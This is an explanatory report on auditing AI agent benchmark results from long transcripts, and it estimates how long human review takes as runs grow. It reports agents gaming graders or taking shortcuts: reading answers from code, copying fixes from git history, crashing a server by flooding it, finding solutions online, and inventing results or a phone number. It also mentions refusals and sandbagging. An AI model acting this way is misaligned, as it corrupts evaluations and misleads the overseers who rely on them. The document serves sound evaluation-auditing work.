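# Auditing AI evaluation results when each item is a long agent run

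## What an agent trajectory contains and what an audit checks

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal in a loop. It reads instructions, takes an action such as running a command or opening a web page, reads the result and chooses the next action. Developers, companies and governments test agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with mostly automatic scoring, and use the scores to help decide which systems to release, fund or deploy. Auditing a result means checking whether the score means what people think it means. In older tests, where a model answered a question and stopped, auditing mostly meant checking the questions. Auditing agent results is harder because a pass can follow a thousand actions that nobody has looked at.

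### One run, from instructions to score

Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) built *CORE-Bench* to test whether agents can reproduce published research. They took 90 papers whose code they had managed to rerun and wrote questions about the output, such as the accuracy of a trained model or the label on an axis. Each paper yields three tasks, one at each difficulty level. At the easy level, the agent receives the finished output and only has to find the answer in it. At the medium level, it receives a Dockerfile, which contains instructions for rebuilding the software environment, and has to run the code. At the hard level, it has little more than the README file and must install everything and work out the right command.

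Each of these tasks is an *item*, which consists of the instructions, the environment (here a virtual machine that holds the paper's code) and the grader that scores the result. A *run* is one attempt by one agent at one item. Terms vary between groups; for example, Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses "task" for item and "trial" for run.

*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides a run into inputs, execution and outputs. The inputs are everything the agent has before it acts. Some come from the benchmark and some from the *scaffold*, which is the prompts, tools and control loop that turn a language model into an agent. The company that serves the model may also add a system prompt, so reconstructing the full inputs can take some work.

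Execution is a loop in which the model writes reasoning and requests a tool call, the scaffold carries out the call, and the result or error message goes back to the model for the next step. The loop continues until the agent submits an answer or hits a limit on steps, time or money. In the first CORE-Bench tests, the limit was $4 of model use per item. Runs range from a handful of calls to thousands. The sequence of reasoning, actions and tool outputs is the *trajectory*, and the written record of it is the *transcript*, which some researchers call a log or trace. A reviewer has only the transcript, and a statement in it may not be true. Anthropic points out that an agent can write that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the database contains a reservation.

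The outputs are the final submission and its grading. In CORE-Bench, the agent writes its answers to a file, and the *grader* compares them with results that Siegel and colleagues obtained by reproducing each paper three times by hand. Numerical answers must fall within a 95% prediction interval around those results. The score depends only on the answers, and the agent passes an item only if it gets every question right.

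### The run that read the labels

*Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) includes excerpts from a run by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 that shows how much this leaves out. The CORE-Bench task required the agent to run three scripts in order, to encode the data, train a model and draw a plot. The agent then had to report the labels of the orange and blue lines in the finished plot.

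About sixteen messages in, the agent opened the plotting script, whose code labels the two plotted lines "top_1 distances" and "top_2 distances". About ten messages later, the agent acknowledged in its reasoning that the task was to run the scripts, then wrote, "I wonder if I could just run minimal steps quickly instead." It ran none of the three scripts. A human reviewer graded the run 3 on a scale from 0 to 3, the grade for a clear violation that affects pass rates.

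Suppose a second agent had done all the encoding, training and plotting, and had then read the labels off the picture. Its answer file would match the first agent's character for character, so neither the grader nor a person who looked only at the answers could tell the two runs apart. To prevent cheating, Siegel and colleagues gave every item at least one question that an agent should not be able to guess, and they ran each item on its own isolated machine so that agents could not tamper with the scoring. Neither precaution addresses the first agent's run, which involved no guessing or tampering. Only the transcript shows that the first agent opened one file and never ran the three scripts. The item was not unusual, since Mohl and colleagues found that CORE-Bench items at the easy and medium levels frequently exposed their answers in plotting code or results files.

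People read CORE-Bench results as evidence that agents can reproduce research, but this run is not evidence of that. The agent found the label by opening the plotting script, which probably wouldn't have helped if the question had been about the model's accuracy after training. Not everyone would call this a fault, since an engineer who wanted to know the label might well open the script too. Anthropic also advises evaluators that it is often better to grade what an agent produced than the path it took, because agents regularly find valid approaches that the designers missed. That is sensible advice for writing a grader, but it doesn't settle what the score is evidence of.

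In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman define cheating roughly as exploiting a gap between what a task should measure and how the evaluators implemented it, so that the model solves the task in a way that undermines the measurement. NIST, the US standards agency that published their work, does not limit the term to runs that violate an explicit rule in the prompt. Because the definition is about measurement, "shortcut", meaning a way to satisfy the grader without doing the intended task, is a more fitting and neutral term than "cheating".

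### Checking items and checking runs

A multiple-choice item has a question, a few options and an answer key. Once an expert has confirmed that the question is clear and the key is correct, the item is sound for every model, because each model responds with only a letter. Models can still memorise or guess answers, but the chance of guessing correctly is known (one in four, with four options), and rechecking a model's answers would not reveal memorisation or guessing.

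Agent items need that kind of check too. Anthropic describes a fault found in an audit of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work. One item requires a script but doesn't specify a file path, while its tests check for the script at one particular path. Someone can find such a fault once and fix it for everyone, but a one-time check cannot establish what a particular agent will do with an item that looks sound.

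CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, searched its old transcripts for shortcuts and found that their use depended heavily on the model. Cybench is a set of 40 hacking puzzles, each with a secret string as its answer. The search found three instances of GPT-5 solving a puzzle by finding the solution online, one of OpenAI's o3 doing so, and none for the other nine models. On SWE-bench Verified, where agents repair real bugs in open-source software, o4-mini passed five items with code that satisfied the tests but clearly would not have worked as a repair. CAISI found no such code from GPT-5, o3, Claude Opus 4 or DeepSeek's R1. The comparison is rough because the number of attempts per model varied on some benchmarks and the search may have missed cases. Still, an evaluator who approved the Cybench items after reading only Claude's runs would have had no warning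 that GPT-5 found solutions online.

Changing the scaffold can spoil a result in the same way, even if the items stay the same. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) evaluated nine models on nine benchmarks, including τ-Bench, in which an agent handles customer-service requests under a written company policy. One scaffold in the official τ-Bench code included actual benchmark items among the worked examples it gave the model. They discovered this by analysing the transcripts, after paying for the runs, and had to drop that scaffold from their results.

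Each attempt needs its own check, even when the same agent repeats the same item. A model can behave differently from one attempt to the next, so an agent that worked honestly in one attempt may find a shortcut in a later one. Attempts can also contaminate each other. In some of its internal tests, Anthropic observed Claude gaining an unfair advantage by examining the git history (the record of changes to a codebase) left by previous attempts. Checking only the first attempt would have missed this problem, because there were no earlier attempts to copy from.

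The number of transcripts to check is the number of items times models times scaffolds times repeats. The UK's AI Security Institute ran agents based on nine models on 71 hacking exercises with a single type of scaffold. Its *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* reports 6,390 transcripts, which works out to ten attempts per model on each exercise. An expert could review 71 multiple-choice questions in a day or two, but reading these transcripts would take much longer because many are as long as a novel.

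### What an audit looks for

Kirgis and colleagues read hundreds of transcripts from public benchmarks, compared their findings with reports from organisations that test AI systems for safety, and sorted the problems by which inference from a benchmark score each one undermines. People who rely on a score infer that it reflects the agent's ability, that the ability will be useful outside the test, and that an agent with that ability is safe to deploy. The first inference can be wrong because the score is too high or too low, so an auditor has four kinds of problem to look for.

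| What the audit looks for | Inference that fails | Forms it takes |
|---|---|---|
| False pass | From score to ability | Looking up the answers; shortcuts; tampering with the evaluation code |
| False fail | From score to ability | Missing or broken tools; grading faults; refusals; deliberate underperformance |
| Result that will not carry over to real use | From ability to usefulness | Limits of the scaffold; tight budgets; recurring obstacles; partial skills that the score misses; poor quality in work that passes |
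| Harmful step | From ability to safe deployment | Costly actions; violations of rules; dangerous reasoning |

The taxonomy collects cases that people happened to find, so it doesn't show how common each form is. Its boundaries also depend on the claim under test, as Kirgis and colleagues concede. Suppose a token budget cuts an agent off halfway. The run is a false fail if the benchmark is presented as measuring hacking ability in general. If it is presented as measuring only that agent on that budget, the score is correct, but applying it to an agent with a larger budget would be a mistake.

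A *false pass* is a run that the grader scored as a success although the agent did not show the ability being tested. Mohl and colleagues give an example from SWE-bench Verified in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 searched the project's git history, found the commit where the developers had fixed the same bug, and reproduced their patch, including the explanatory comments. Hamin and Edelman class this as solution contamination, because the agent obtained information that revealed the answer. Their other class is grader gaming. For example, GPT-4o was supposed to make a server hang by exploiting a specific vulnerability, but instead sent it an endless stream of random data until it stopped responding. The grader checked only whether the server was down, so it recorded a success.

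In a *false fail*, the agent loses the point for some reason other than lack of ability. In CORE-Bench, for example, the grader rejected "96.12" from Claude Opus 4.5 because the key said "96.124991…". This was one of several faults in the evaluation, and the model's score more than doubled after repairs and a switch to a less restrictive scaffold. Refusals are also false fails, at least when the aim is to measure what a model could do. One agent AISI tested refused to comply in 10% of its attempts at the hacking exercises, and a pass rate alone counts each refusal as an inability to hack.

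An accurate score can still mislead about real use. Kirgis and colleagues compared models on the airline part of τ-Bench by the share of items each one solves in five attempts out of five, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo scored about the same. But in the transcripts, GPT-4 Turbo was roughly four times as likely to give in when the simulated customer kept pressing for a refund or upgrade that the policy forbids. Only 13 items contained that kind of pressure, so the ratio is rough, but the difference would surely matter to an airline, and real customers push harder than the benchmark does.

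The remaining category is harm on the way to a correct outcome, which Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) call "corrupt success" in *Beyond Task Completion*. An agent can leave the airline's database in the right state but skip an authorisation step, misstate the refund policy to the customer or invent a confirmation along the way. They had GPT-5 check the τ-Bench transcripts of three models against a list of such violations, and it found at least one in 27% to 78% of the successes, depending on the model and the type of customer service. These figures suggest that the problem is common, but they are not a reliable measure of the rate of harm, because they depend on a model's judgement (GPT-5 was also one of the three agents under test) and on a broad list that includes unanswered questions as well as broken rules. Failures can also hide harm. Kapoor and colleagues observe that a web agent scores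 zero whether it declines to answer or leaks a customer's credit card details in a failed attempt.

What an auditor needs from the transcript depends on the purpose of the audit. To judge whether an agent took a forbidden shortcut, the auditor needs the full instructions as well as the actions. To spot a grading fault, the auditor needs the grader's input, rule and decision, which Kirgis and colleagues say every log should include. If the concern is a rare and dangerous act, such as deleting a database, a few confirmed cases are enough to establish the danger, and missing a case is worse than raising a false alarm. To estimate how much shortcuts inflate a score, the auditor must also avoid false alarms and determine whether each shortcut affected the result. For example, CAISI found that all 14 models in one comparison had tried to guess the secret string on at least one Cybench puzzle, and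 that no guess had succeeded. The guesses are evidence of how the models behave, but they did not inflate any scores.

Evaluators disagree about how to audit agent runs. Some think people should read a small number of runs closely, because only a person who understands the task will notice a problem that nobody has thought to look for. Others would have language models read every run, because any sample that people have time to read will miss rare events. A third group would focus on improving the items and graders, because far fewer runs would need reading if the benchmark had no loopholes or grading faults.

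## How reviewer time compares with the length of runs

The choice between these approaches depends partly on how long it would take people to read every transcript. The total is a simple product:

hours of review = items × agents × repeats × reviewers × minutes per transcript ÷ 60

Suppose a benchmark has 500 items, as SWE-bench Verified does, and each transcript takes 40 minutes to review. If one agent (a combination of model and scaffold) attempts each item once and one person reads the transcripts, the review takes 333 hours, or about eight weeks of full-time work. With five attempts per item, and two people independently reading each transcript because a single reader makes mistakes, the review takes 3,333 hours per agent, or nearly two years of full-time work for one person.

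Real evaluations are often this large. One person spending 40 minutes on each transcript would need 4,260 hours to read the 6,390 hacking transcripts that AISI collected. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard comprises 21,730 runs, according to Mohl and colleagues, and reading them at the same pace would take about 14,500 hours. Five attempts per item is also not unusual. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports on its data page *METR Time Horizons* that METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI agents can do, makes about eight attempts per task.

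Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, faced this problem when labelling where coding agents go wrong. They combined seven models with three scaffolds to make 21 agents and kept 89 Terminal-Bench tasks, which gave them 1,794 usable runs with more than 63,000 steps in total. At 40 minutes per run, two readers would have needed about 2,400 hours in total. They judged fully manual labelling prohibitively expensive, so they had Claude Opus 4.6 draft the labels and cite its evidence, and two people then reviewed each complete run. This saves the reviewers time writing labels, but they still have to go through every run.

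### How long reviewers take

The 40-minute figure is one of a handful of published review times. They come from teams building datasets of labelled transcripts, which gave their reviewers quite different tasks.

*Beyond Final Answers* (Badave, Borse and colleagues, 2026) reports the shortest review times, 8 to 12 minutes per transcript, for agents that answer questions about industrial equipment. Reviewers decided whether the agent had made anything up, classified the error, located it and explained their judgement. These runs can be very short, and the sample transcript has four steps. In it, an agent is supposed to look for anomalies in the water flow of a chiller. The detection tool returns nothing, but the last agent in the chain reports that it found anomalies.

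Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues (2026) report in *Counsel* that reviewers took about 20 minutes per transcript for τ-Bench and 30 minutes for DA-Code, a benchmark of data-analysis tasks. The three reviewers each had more than ten years of experience in data science. A model had already gone through every step and flagged suspected errors, and the reviewers only judged whether each flag was right. They skipped transcripts without flags, because reading those would have meant doing the original, more laborious evaluation themselves. Looking for errors that the model missed would therefore take longer.

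In *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), reviewers looked for the errors themselves. They read every model call and tool call in order, recorded the type, evidence and severity of each error, and then rated the whole run. This took an average of 30 minutes for runs on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require web research, and 40 minutes for runs on SWE-bench. Machine-learning researchers then verified the labels in four rounds of 20 minutes each, for totals of about 110 and 120 minutes. Pisupati and colleagues also give about two hours for a SWE-bench transcript, but they cite TRAIL for that number, so it is not a second measurement.

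Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026) report the longest review times, in *AgentHorizon*. They hired a company whose staff recorded themselves doing 850 desktop tasks, with a median of 121 steps, and then reviewed the recordings. The company reported 1.70 hours per recording for the first review, 0.25 for classifying mistakes and 1.20 for a second review, a total of 3.15 hours. Making each recording took another four hours. The recordings last 166 hours in total, or just under 12 minutes each on average, so reviewing a recording took about 16 times its running time.

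| Source | What the reviewers read | Time per transcript | What the time covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Badave and colleagues | Industrial workflows | 8–12 minutes | Finding and classifying made-up content |
| Pisupati and colleagues | τ-Bench; DA-Code | 20; 30 minutes | Checking only the steps that a model flagged |
| Deshpande and colleagues | GAIA; SWE-bench | 30; 40 minutes | One person labelling every error |
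| Deshpande and colleagues | GAIA; SWE-bench | About 110; 120 minutes | The same, plus four rounds of verification |
| Lù and colleagues | Desktop tasks done by people | About 3.15 hours | Two reviews and a check of the mistake category |

The largest of these times is nearly 20 times the smallest, probably largely because some reviews were more thorough than others. Using the formula, reviewing one attempt at each of 500 items takes 1,000 hours at 120 minutes per attempt and 1,575 hours at 3.15 hours per attempt. Both review times already include the work of more than one reviewer or more than one pass, so multiplying them by the number of reviewers would count some of the work twice.

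Each team's task differed somewhat from an auditor's. An auditor who only checks whether the agent looked up the answer could be faster than someone labelling every error. But deciding whether a shortcut affected the score can require material outside the transcript. Mohl and colleagues' reviewers could consult the benchmark's code, search the web and ask a language model for help, and some of their judgements required a deep understanding of how the benchmark worked. Deshpande and colleagues told their reviewers not to check facts outside the transcript and noted that such checks would take more time.

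This kind of work can also take much longer than planned. The AgentHorizon project was supposed to take 1,960 hours, including making the recordings, but took 6,077.5. Lù and colleagues attribute the overrun to extra review passes they added while calibrating the labels.

### How long runs have become

The runs in these datasets are short by current standards. A typical failed run in the Terminal-Bench data of Zhao and colleagues has 27 steps, and the SWE-bench runs used by Deshpande and colleagues average about 33 recorded model and tool calls. Many software benchmarks are designed to keep runs short. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), they often cap spending at roughly $1 to $10 per task, and the runs last minutes or at most hours.

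Newer benchmarks set much higher limits because their tasks are whole projects. Evaluators usually measure the length of these runs in tokens, the units of text that a language model reads and writes, typically a word or part of a word. *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, 2026) has 20 tasks, such as building a working copy of a large web application. Its runs averaged 31 million tokens, and the longest used 877 million.

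MirrorCode, which Epoch AI developed with METR, requires agents to rebuild existing programs without seeing the source code. Epoch AI estimates that the hardest ones would take a human engineer weeks to months to rebuild. Its public leaderboard allows up to 10 billion tokens and seven days per attempt, though a run may use far less. The news site The Decoder reported that one run outside that time limit lasted 19 days and cost $2,600.

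Research tasks can be long too. In *Transect*, Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) analysed a run in which an agent based on Claude Opus 4.7 had to devise a method for detecting harmful changes in a model's input data, test it and write a conference paper about it. The main agent made 554 tool calls and launched 79 sub-agents, each to work on a delegated part of the task. The run generated almost 13 million tokens, 89% of them in the sub-agents' work.

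Mohl and colleagues give an even higher range of 100 million to 1 billion tokens per task for some evaluations, and conclude that reviewing such runs manually is infeasible. They cite two other 2026 papers for the range, one on AISI's simulated cyberattacks and one on MirrorCode.

The tasks will probably keep getting longer, because agents keep getting better at long tasks. METR tracks this improvement with a measure called the time horizon. It times people on a set of tasks, runs each model on the same tasks and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the time people took. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives it a 50% chance of success. Pisupati and colleagues quote a 2025 estimate that the horizon doubles every seven months, or slightly more than triples every year.

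METR has had to add longer tasks as models have improved. It wrote in its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) that most tasks behind its original estimates take people eight hours or less, and that frontier models could already complete many of them. In January 2026, METR (2026) raised the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. A time horizon measures how long a person would need for a task, not how long the agent's transcript is, and two agents can complete the same eight-hour task with transcripts of very different lengths. But an evaluator who wants to find the limit of a model's ability has to set tasks near or beyond its time horizon, and those tasks generally take more steps.

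Longer tasks also make the reading time per transcript matter more than the number of transcripts. A model's entry on the MirrorCode leaderboard consists of 30 tasks with three attempts each, or only 90 transcripts. If each took 40 minutes to read, one person could finish in a week and a half. But nobody could read a week of an agent's work in 40 minutes as carefully as Deshpande and colleagues' reviewers read 33 steps.

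### From tokens to reading time

By a common rule of thumb, a token is roughly 0.75 English words, and adults typically read English prose silently at 238 words per minute. At that rate, a million tokens would take about 52.5 hours to read. Reading the whole 13-million-token research run would take about 680 hours, a run of 100 million tokens about 5,250 hours, and a run of 1 billion about 52,500 hours, or some 30 years of full-time work. In an eight-hour day, a reviewer could read about 150,000 tokens, just over 1% of the research run.

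Both assumptions are unreliable because transcripts contain code and error messages. These split into more tokens per word than ordinary prose, which makes the estimate too high, but they also take longer to understand, which makes it too low.

A much larger problem is that many token counts include the same text over and over. A language model keeps no memory of earlier calls, so the scaffold resends the conversation so far at every step. If a run has N steps and each adds k tokens, the transcript contains kN tokens. But the model processes k tokens at the first step, 2k at the second and so on, for a total of kN(N + 1)/2. With 200 steps of 1,000 tokens each, the transcript is 200,000 tokens long and the model processes 20.1 million. A reviewer would read the transcript once, in about 10 hours, but an estimate based on the processed total would exceed 1,000 hours. Real runs don't follow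 the formula exactly, because scaffolds shorten or summarise the conversation when it gets too long.

In SWE-Marathon, total token counts greatly overstate how long a run takes to review. Vaughan (2026), a blogger who summarised the benchmark's results, writes that the model wrote only about 0.5% of all tokens. The rest was material sent to the model, including system prompts, tool definitions and accumulated outputs. Reading all 31 million tokens of an average run would take about 1,630 hours. If the model wrote 0.5% of them, its own writing comes to 155,000 tokens, or about eight hours of reading. The full transcript would take longer because a reviewer also needs to see each tool output once, but still far less than 1,630 hours.

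Token totals also depend heavily on the scaffold. Vaughan reports that GPT-5.5 used a median of 0.40 million tokens per SWE-Marathon run in one scaffold and 4.8 million in another. Transcripts from the second scaffold may well be longer, but they don't necessarily contain 12 times as much to read.

| Run or evaluation | Tokens | What the count includes | Reading time at face value |
|---|---|---|---|
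| Research run analysed by Pilditch and colleagues | Almost 13 million | Tokens "generated", so probably little or no repeated context | About 680 hours |
| Average SWE-Marathon run | 31 million | Almost entirely material sent to the model, much of it repeatedly | About 1,630 hours |
| Longest SWE-Marathon run | 877 million | Probably the same | About 46,000 hours |
| Range given by Mohl and colleagues | 100 million to 1 billion | Unclear | About 5,250 to 52,500 hours |
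| MirrorCode leaderboard | 10 billion | A budget for each attempt | Not meaningful |

The research run is therefore a better guide to how much reviewers would have to read than the much larger numbers below it. Taken literally, "generated" tokens are those the models wrote, excluding context sent again. In that case, 680 hours is a fair estimate of the time needed to read the models' writing, and tool outputs would add to it. If the count includes repeated context, the estimate is too high. The range from Mohl and colleagues is harder to interpret. If the model wrote only 0.5% of those tokens, as in SWE-Marathon, reading its writing would take about 26 hours at the low end and 260 at the high end. That is still far too long to do for every run, but much less than the 30 years it would take to read every token at the high end.

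Even a file's token count can be misleading. Deshpande and colleagues found that the raw files for their runs averaged about 287,000 tokens for GAIA and 617,000 for SWE-bench. By the same arithmetic, those files would take 15 and 32 hours to read. Their reviewers finished in 30 and 40 minutes, about 30 times faster for GAIA and almost 50 times faster for SWE-bench. Some of the difference must come from metadata and repeated text in the files, and some from people skimming, but the published averages don't show how much comes from each.

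### Why review time need not follow length

The TRAIL averages also suggest that review time does not grow in proportion to the length of a run. The SWE-bench runs had about four times as many recorded steps as the GAIA runs and about twice as many tokens in their files, but took only a third longer to review. In Counsel, DA-Code runs took longer to review than τ-Bench runs, although they typically have fewer steps. The agent writes more at each step in DA-Code, and the reviewers had to follow code.

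Much of a long transcript is routine, such as a file listing or a software installation log, and an experienced reader can tell at a glance that it doesn't matter. Searching for a web address or the name of a test file can lead straight to a suspicious step, and software such as Transect lets reviewers jump between the main events of a run. These methods save the most time when the reviewer has a narrow question. For example, someone who wants to know whether an agent opened a project's git history can search for the relevant commands and ignore almost everything else.

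Long runs are also slower to review than their length suggests, partly because an error can occur many steps before its first visible consequence. Zhao and colleagues describe a run in which GPT-5 had to build a website inside an existing code repository. At step 2, its command to enter the repository failed without an error message. The agent assumed that it had worked and built the site in the wrong directory. Nothing looked wrong until step 23, when the agent tried to save its work and got a message that it was not in a repository. A reviewer who notices that message has to go back through 21 steps to find the cause, and the command at step 2 looks harmless to anyone who doesn't already know what happened.

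This pattern is common in their data. In failed runs, the decisive error came at a median of step 7, and the first visible sign of trouble came around step 16. A reviewer can scroll back and forth through a run of 27 steps, but in a run of thousands, many more earlier steps might explain a later one, and the reviewer may no longer remember them.

Skimming works well for events that stand out but is poor at catching errors that leave no sign of trouble. In one recording from Lù and colleagues, the instructions required a logo with a triangle, and the person drew a pentagon but did the rest, including the recolouring and export, as requested. Nothing in the 115 steps looks like a failure unless the reviewer compares the shape with the instructions.

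Sub-agents also make a run harder to review because their work can't be read as a single sequence. To follow the research run, a reviewer would have to track what the main agent asked each of 79 sub-agents to do, what each one did, and how the main agent interpreted the result. Pilditch and colleagues point out that agents running in parallel can produce more text in the same time, and that their interactions and shared resources make a run harder to follow. Reading only the main agent's part would save most of the time, but the reviewer would miss the 89% of tokens that came from the sub-agents. If a sub-agent invented a result, the main agent's part might contain only the invented number.

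Qualified reviewers can be hard to find even when there is enough money to pay them. Deshpande and colleagues paid reviewers $12.66 per transcript. At that rate, the 5,000 readings in the example of 500 items, five attempts and two readers would cost about $63,000, which many AI developers could afford. Those reviewers were experienced in software engineering and debugging, which suited the transcripts they had. But reviewing a simulated cyberattack requires someone who understands computer security, and reviewing the research run requires someone who can judge machine-learning experiments. Such people are scarce and usually have other work. Pilditch and colleagues add that new agents now arrive more often, which leaves less time to examine each one before the next appears.

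Hiring more reviewers helps more with many short runs than with one long run. Twenty people could review 3,333 hours of separate transcripts in about a month. But if they split one long run between them, the person who reads the consequence of an error may not have seen its cause.

No published study appears to have measured how review time changes with the length of a run. Such a study would need to time the same reviewers, with the same instructions, on short and long runs of similar tasks. The TRAIL comparison rests on two averages from different benchmarks, so it can't support a general rule. There is also no measured review time for any run like the 13-million-token one, so it is uncertain whether a careful review of such a run would take days or months.

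A second estimate puts the review time for the research run at roughly 65 to 75 hours, about a tenth of the 680 hours that the token count implies, so the uncertainty is wide. In TRAIL, reviewers spent about 1.2 minutes on each recorded step of a SWE-bench run. At that pace, the main agent's 554 tool calls would take about 11 hours, or 23 if each tool call comes with a separate model call to review. Treating each sub-agent as one more 40-minute transcript adds 53 hours. The second estimate is probably too low, since the sub-agents generated nearly 150,000 tokens each on average and a reviewer would also have to work out how their results fit together. Even at 65 hours per run, one person working full time could review only about 27 such runs in a year.

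## The case for people reading a few runs closely

If one person can carefully review only a few dozen very long runs in a year, one response is to do fewer runs and study them well. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) argue for this approach in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*. In an open-world evaluation, an agent gets a long, messy task, usually in a real setting, and evaluators judge its performance by "small-sample qualitative analysis rather than benchmark-scale automation".

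The argument starts from two weaknesses of benchmarks. Scores can rise faster than real ability, because benchmark items need precise instructions and an automatic grader, and a developer can train a model on tasks specified in the same way. Scores can also be too low, because an agent may fail an item for a reason unrelated to the ability being tested, such as meeting a CAPTCHA (a puzzle websites use to keep out bots). Nobody can step in across hundreds of items, but with a single task, someone can solve the CAPTCHA and let the agent carry on.

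Kapoor and colleagues also have a different goal from most benchmark designers. Measuring how well an agent does on average requires a large sample, but they want to know the most an agent can do with a generous budget, since abilities that are expensive today may soon be widespread. Even a single success is evidence of what an agent can do. Large samples would also be very expensive at this scale. One of their examples, an Anthropic experiment in which Claude agents wrote a C compiler, cost about $20,000.

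They present open-world evaluations as a complement to benchmarks. Reading transcripts, which serves as a check on the score in a benchmark, makes up most of an open-world evaluation. The result therefore depends heavily on who reads the transcripts and how.

### Publishing an app

Kapoor and colleagues set up CRUX to run open-world evaluations regularly. In the first, an agent had to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The team kept the programming easy because they were more interested in whether the agent could deal with certificates, a public privacy policy, compliance forms and Apple's reviewers.

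The agent was based on Claude Opus 4.6 and used OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold that supports long-running tasks. It had a virtual Mac and its own email, GitHub and Apple developer accounts. Setting this up took about eight hours of human work and $50 of model use. The team did two practice runs to find bugs in the setup, ending both before anything was submitted to Apple. They told the agent that it was in an evaluation and that avoidable requests for help would count against it. They also said it could freely ask for help with things like CAPTCHAs.

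In about 45 minutes, the agent built a breathing-exercise app, published a privacy policy, filled in Apple's forms and submitted the app. Apple approved it ten days later. The run cost about $1,000, of which only $25 went on building and submitting the app. The rest went on checking whether Apple had replied, which the team had set the agent to do every five minutes.

People intervened five times. Kapoor and colleagues attribute four of the interventions to Apple's requirements or to infrastructure, including a scaffold crash. The fifth was the agent's fault, because it couldn't find login details the team had already provided. After a team member suggested reusing them, it found a stored access key and carried on.

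The team logged the agent's actions, reasoning and screenshots, checked the run once a day and analysed the logs in depth afterwards. They found that the agent had made up a phone number for Apple's form, although it had asked the team for credentials earlier in the run. They also found that, while it waited, the agent had begun without prompting to delegate status checks to sub-agents and keep shorter memory files, which cut the running cost from $35 an hour to $3. At the original rate, ten days of waiting would have cost about $8,400.

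A grader that checked only whether the app was in the store would have missed both. The run is still a valid pass because the agent did publish the app, but anyone thinking of letting an agent fill in official forms would want to know about the made-up number.

### Two research projects

The later CRUX experiments were much harder for the agents. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) introduced shadow evaluations. The researchers took the central question of a finished but unpublished paper, asked an agent to answer it and write its own paper, and had the original authors grade the result like a conference submission. The agent couldn't look up the findings, and the graders had already spent months on the same question.

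They did this with two papers. One was about whether researchers can measure and control a language model's personality traits by changing its weights. The other was about a detector that warns when new data have made a certain kind of model less accurate. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw and had $3,000 of model use, extra computing power for experiments, and five days, which the team later extended to six.

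The original authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. Readers could not tell from the final papers alone why the agents had failed. If broken tools or a lack of money had stopped the agents, the rejections would have been false fails and weak evidence about whether agents can do research. The logs make those explanations less likely, because they show that the agents debugged their own computing problems, ran hundreds of experiments and finished with more than half of their model budgets unspent.

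According to Kirgis and colleagues, the agents failed mostly because of poor judgement and an inability to change course. The agent on the personality project planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. The agent on the detector project tried six approaches, gave up on all six within fourteen hours, and spent the rest of its time on a paper arguing that no such detector could work. Both agents had AI reviewers, and the self-reviews never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. They also drifted from explicit instructions, and both papers exceeded the page limit.

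The team also checked for cheating by reviewing the raw model calls and all the code the agents had committed. They found no significant attempt to misrepresent results. Sub-agents invented or misreported results five times, but the main agent caught every case before the final draft. Someone who read only the papers would not have had this evidence.

To check whether OpenClaw had caused the mistakes, they repeated the detector project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold. That agent made many of the same mistakes, although it used its whole model budget in just over two days and the OpenClaw agent had left most of its budget unused.

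### Which runs to read

A CRUX team has few enough runs to look at all of them, but an evaluator with thousands of benchmark runs has to choose which to read. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) recommends either a random sample, which a later section covers, or a purposeful one, in which the reviewer picks runs that are more likely to be informative. The table lists some of the runs it suggests, with possible explanations for each pattern.

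| Runs to look for | What may be behind them |
|---|---|
| Successes with suspiciously few steps | A shortcut |
| Runs that end close to a limit on steps or tokens | Faulty tools, or a badly designed task |
| Items with very different scores across repeated attempts | A shortcut that the agent finds only sometimes, or an unstable environment |
| Hard items solved by a model that fails easier ones | A leaked answer to the hard item, or a fault in the easy one |
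| Scores just above or below the pass mark | A grading fault |

The CORE-Bench run in which GPT-5.4 read the plot labels from the code fits the first row. An agent that had run all three scripts would normally have needed more steps, so sorting the successful runs by length could well have led a reviewer to it. But this method would miss an agent that spent hundreds of steps looking for a shortcut, because a run that long would look like honest work.

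Dubois and colleagues also suggest sampling transcripts of different lengths, since behaviour may vary with length, and oversampling rare but important categories. Their advice takes little effort to follow because most of the information needed, such as scores, step counts and error messages, is already in the logs.

### Reading part of a transcript

Reviewers can cover more runs by reading only part of some of them. Dubois and colleagues say that some transcripts should be read in full, but for others it can be enough to read the start and the end. The start usually shows the instructions and how the agent approached them, and the end shows what it submitted. If a search has found a suspicious event, they suggest reading the turns around it, for example five before and five after.

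This works well when the event and its explanation are close together. If an agent opens a file that contains the answer, the next few turns will probably show whether it used the answer. It works less well when a mistake surfaces much later. In the website run that Zhao and colleagues describe, a reviewer who started five steps before the first error message would see an agent working sensibly in the wrong directory, but would miss the much earlier failed command that had left it there.

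Reading only the start and end has a similar weakness. Someone who read the start of the app run and then skipped to Apple's approval could easily have missed the phone number, which was one entry in one of several forms. Partial reading is therefore better for checking a specific suspicion than for concluding that a run has no problems.

### Noticing what nobody thought to look for

The best argument for having people read runs is that they can notice problems nobody anticipated. Someone who writes an automatic check has to know what to look for, and a list of ways to cheat on an app-publishing task would probably not have included inventing a phone number. A person who reads the form and knows the team could have supplied a real number can see that something is wrong.

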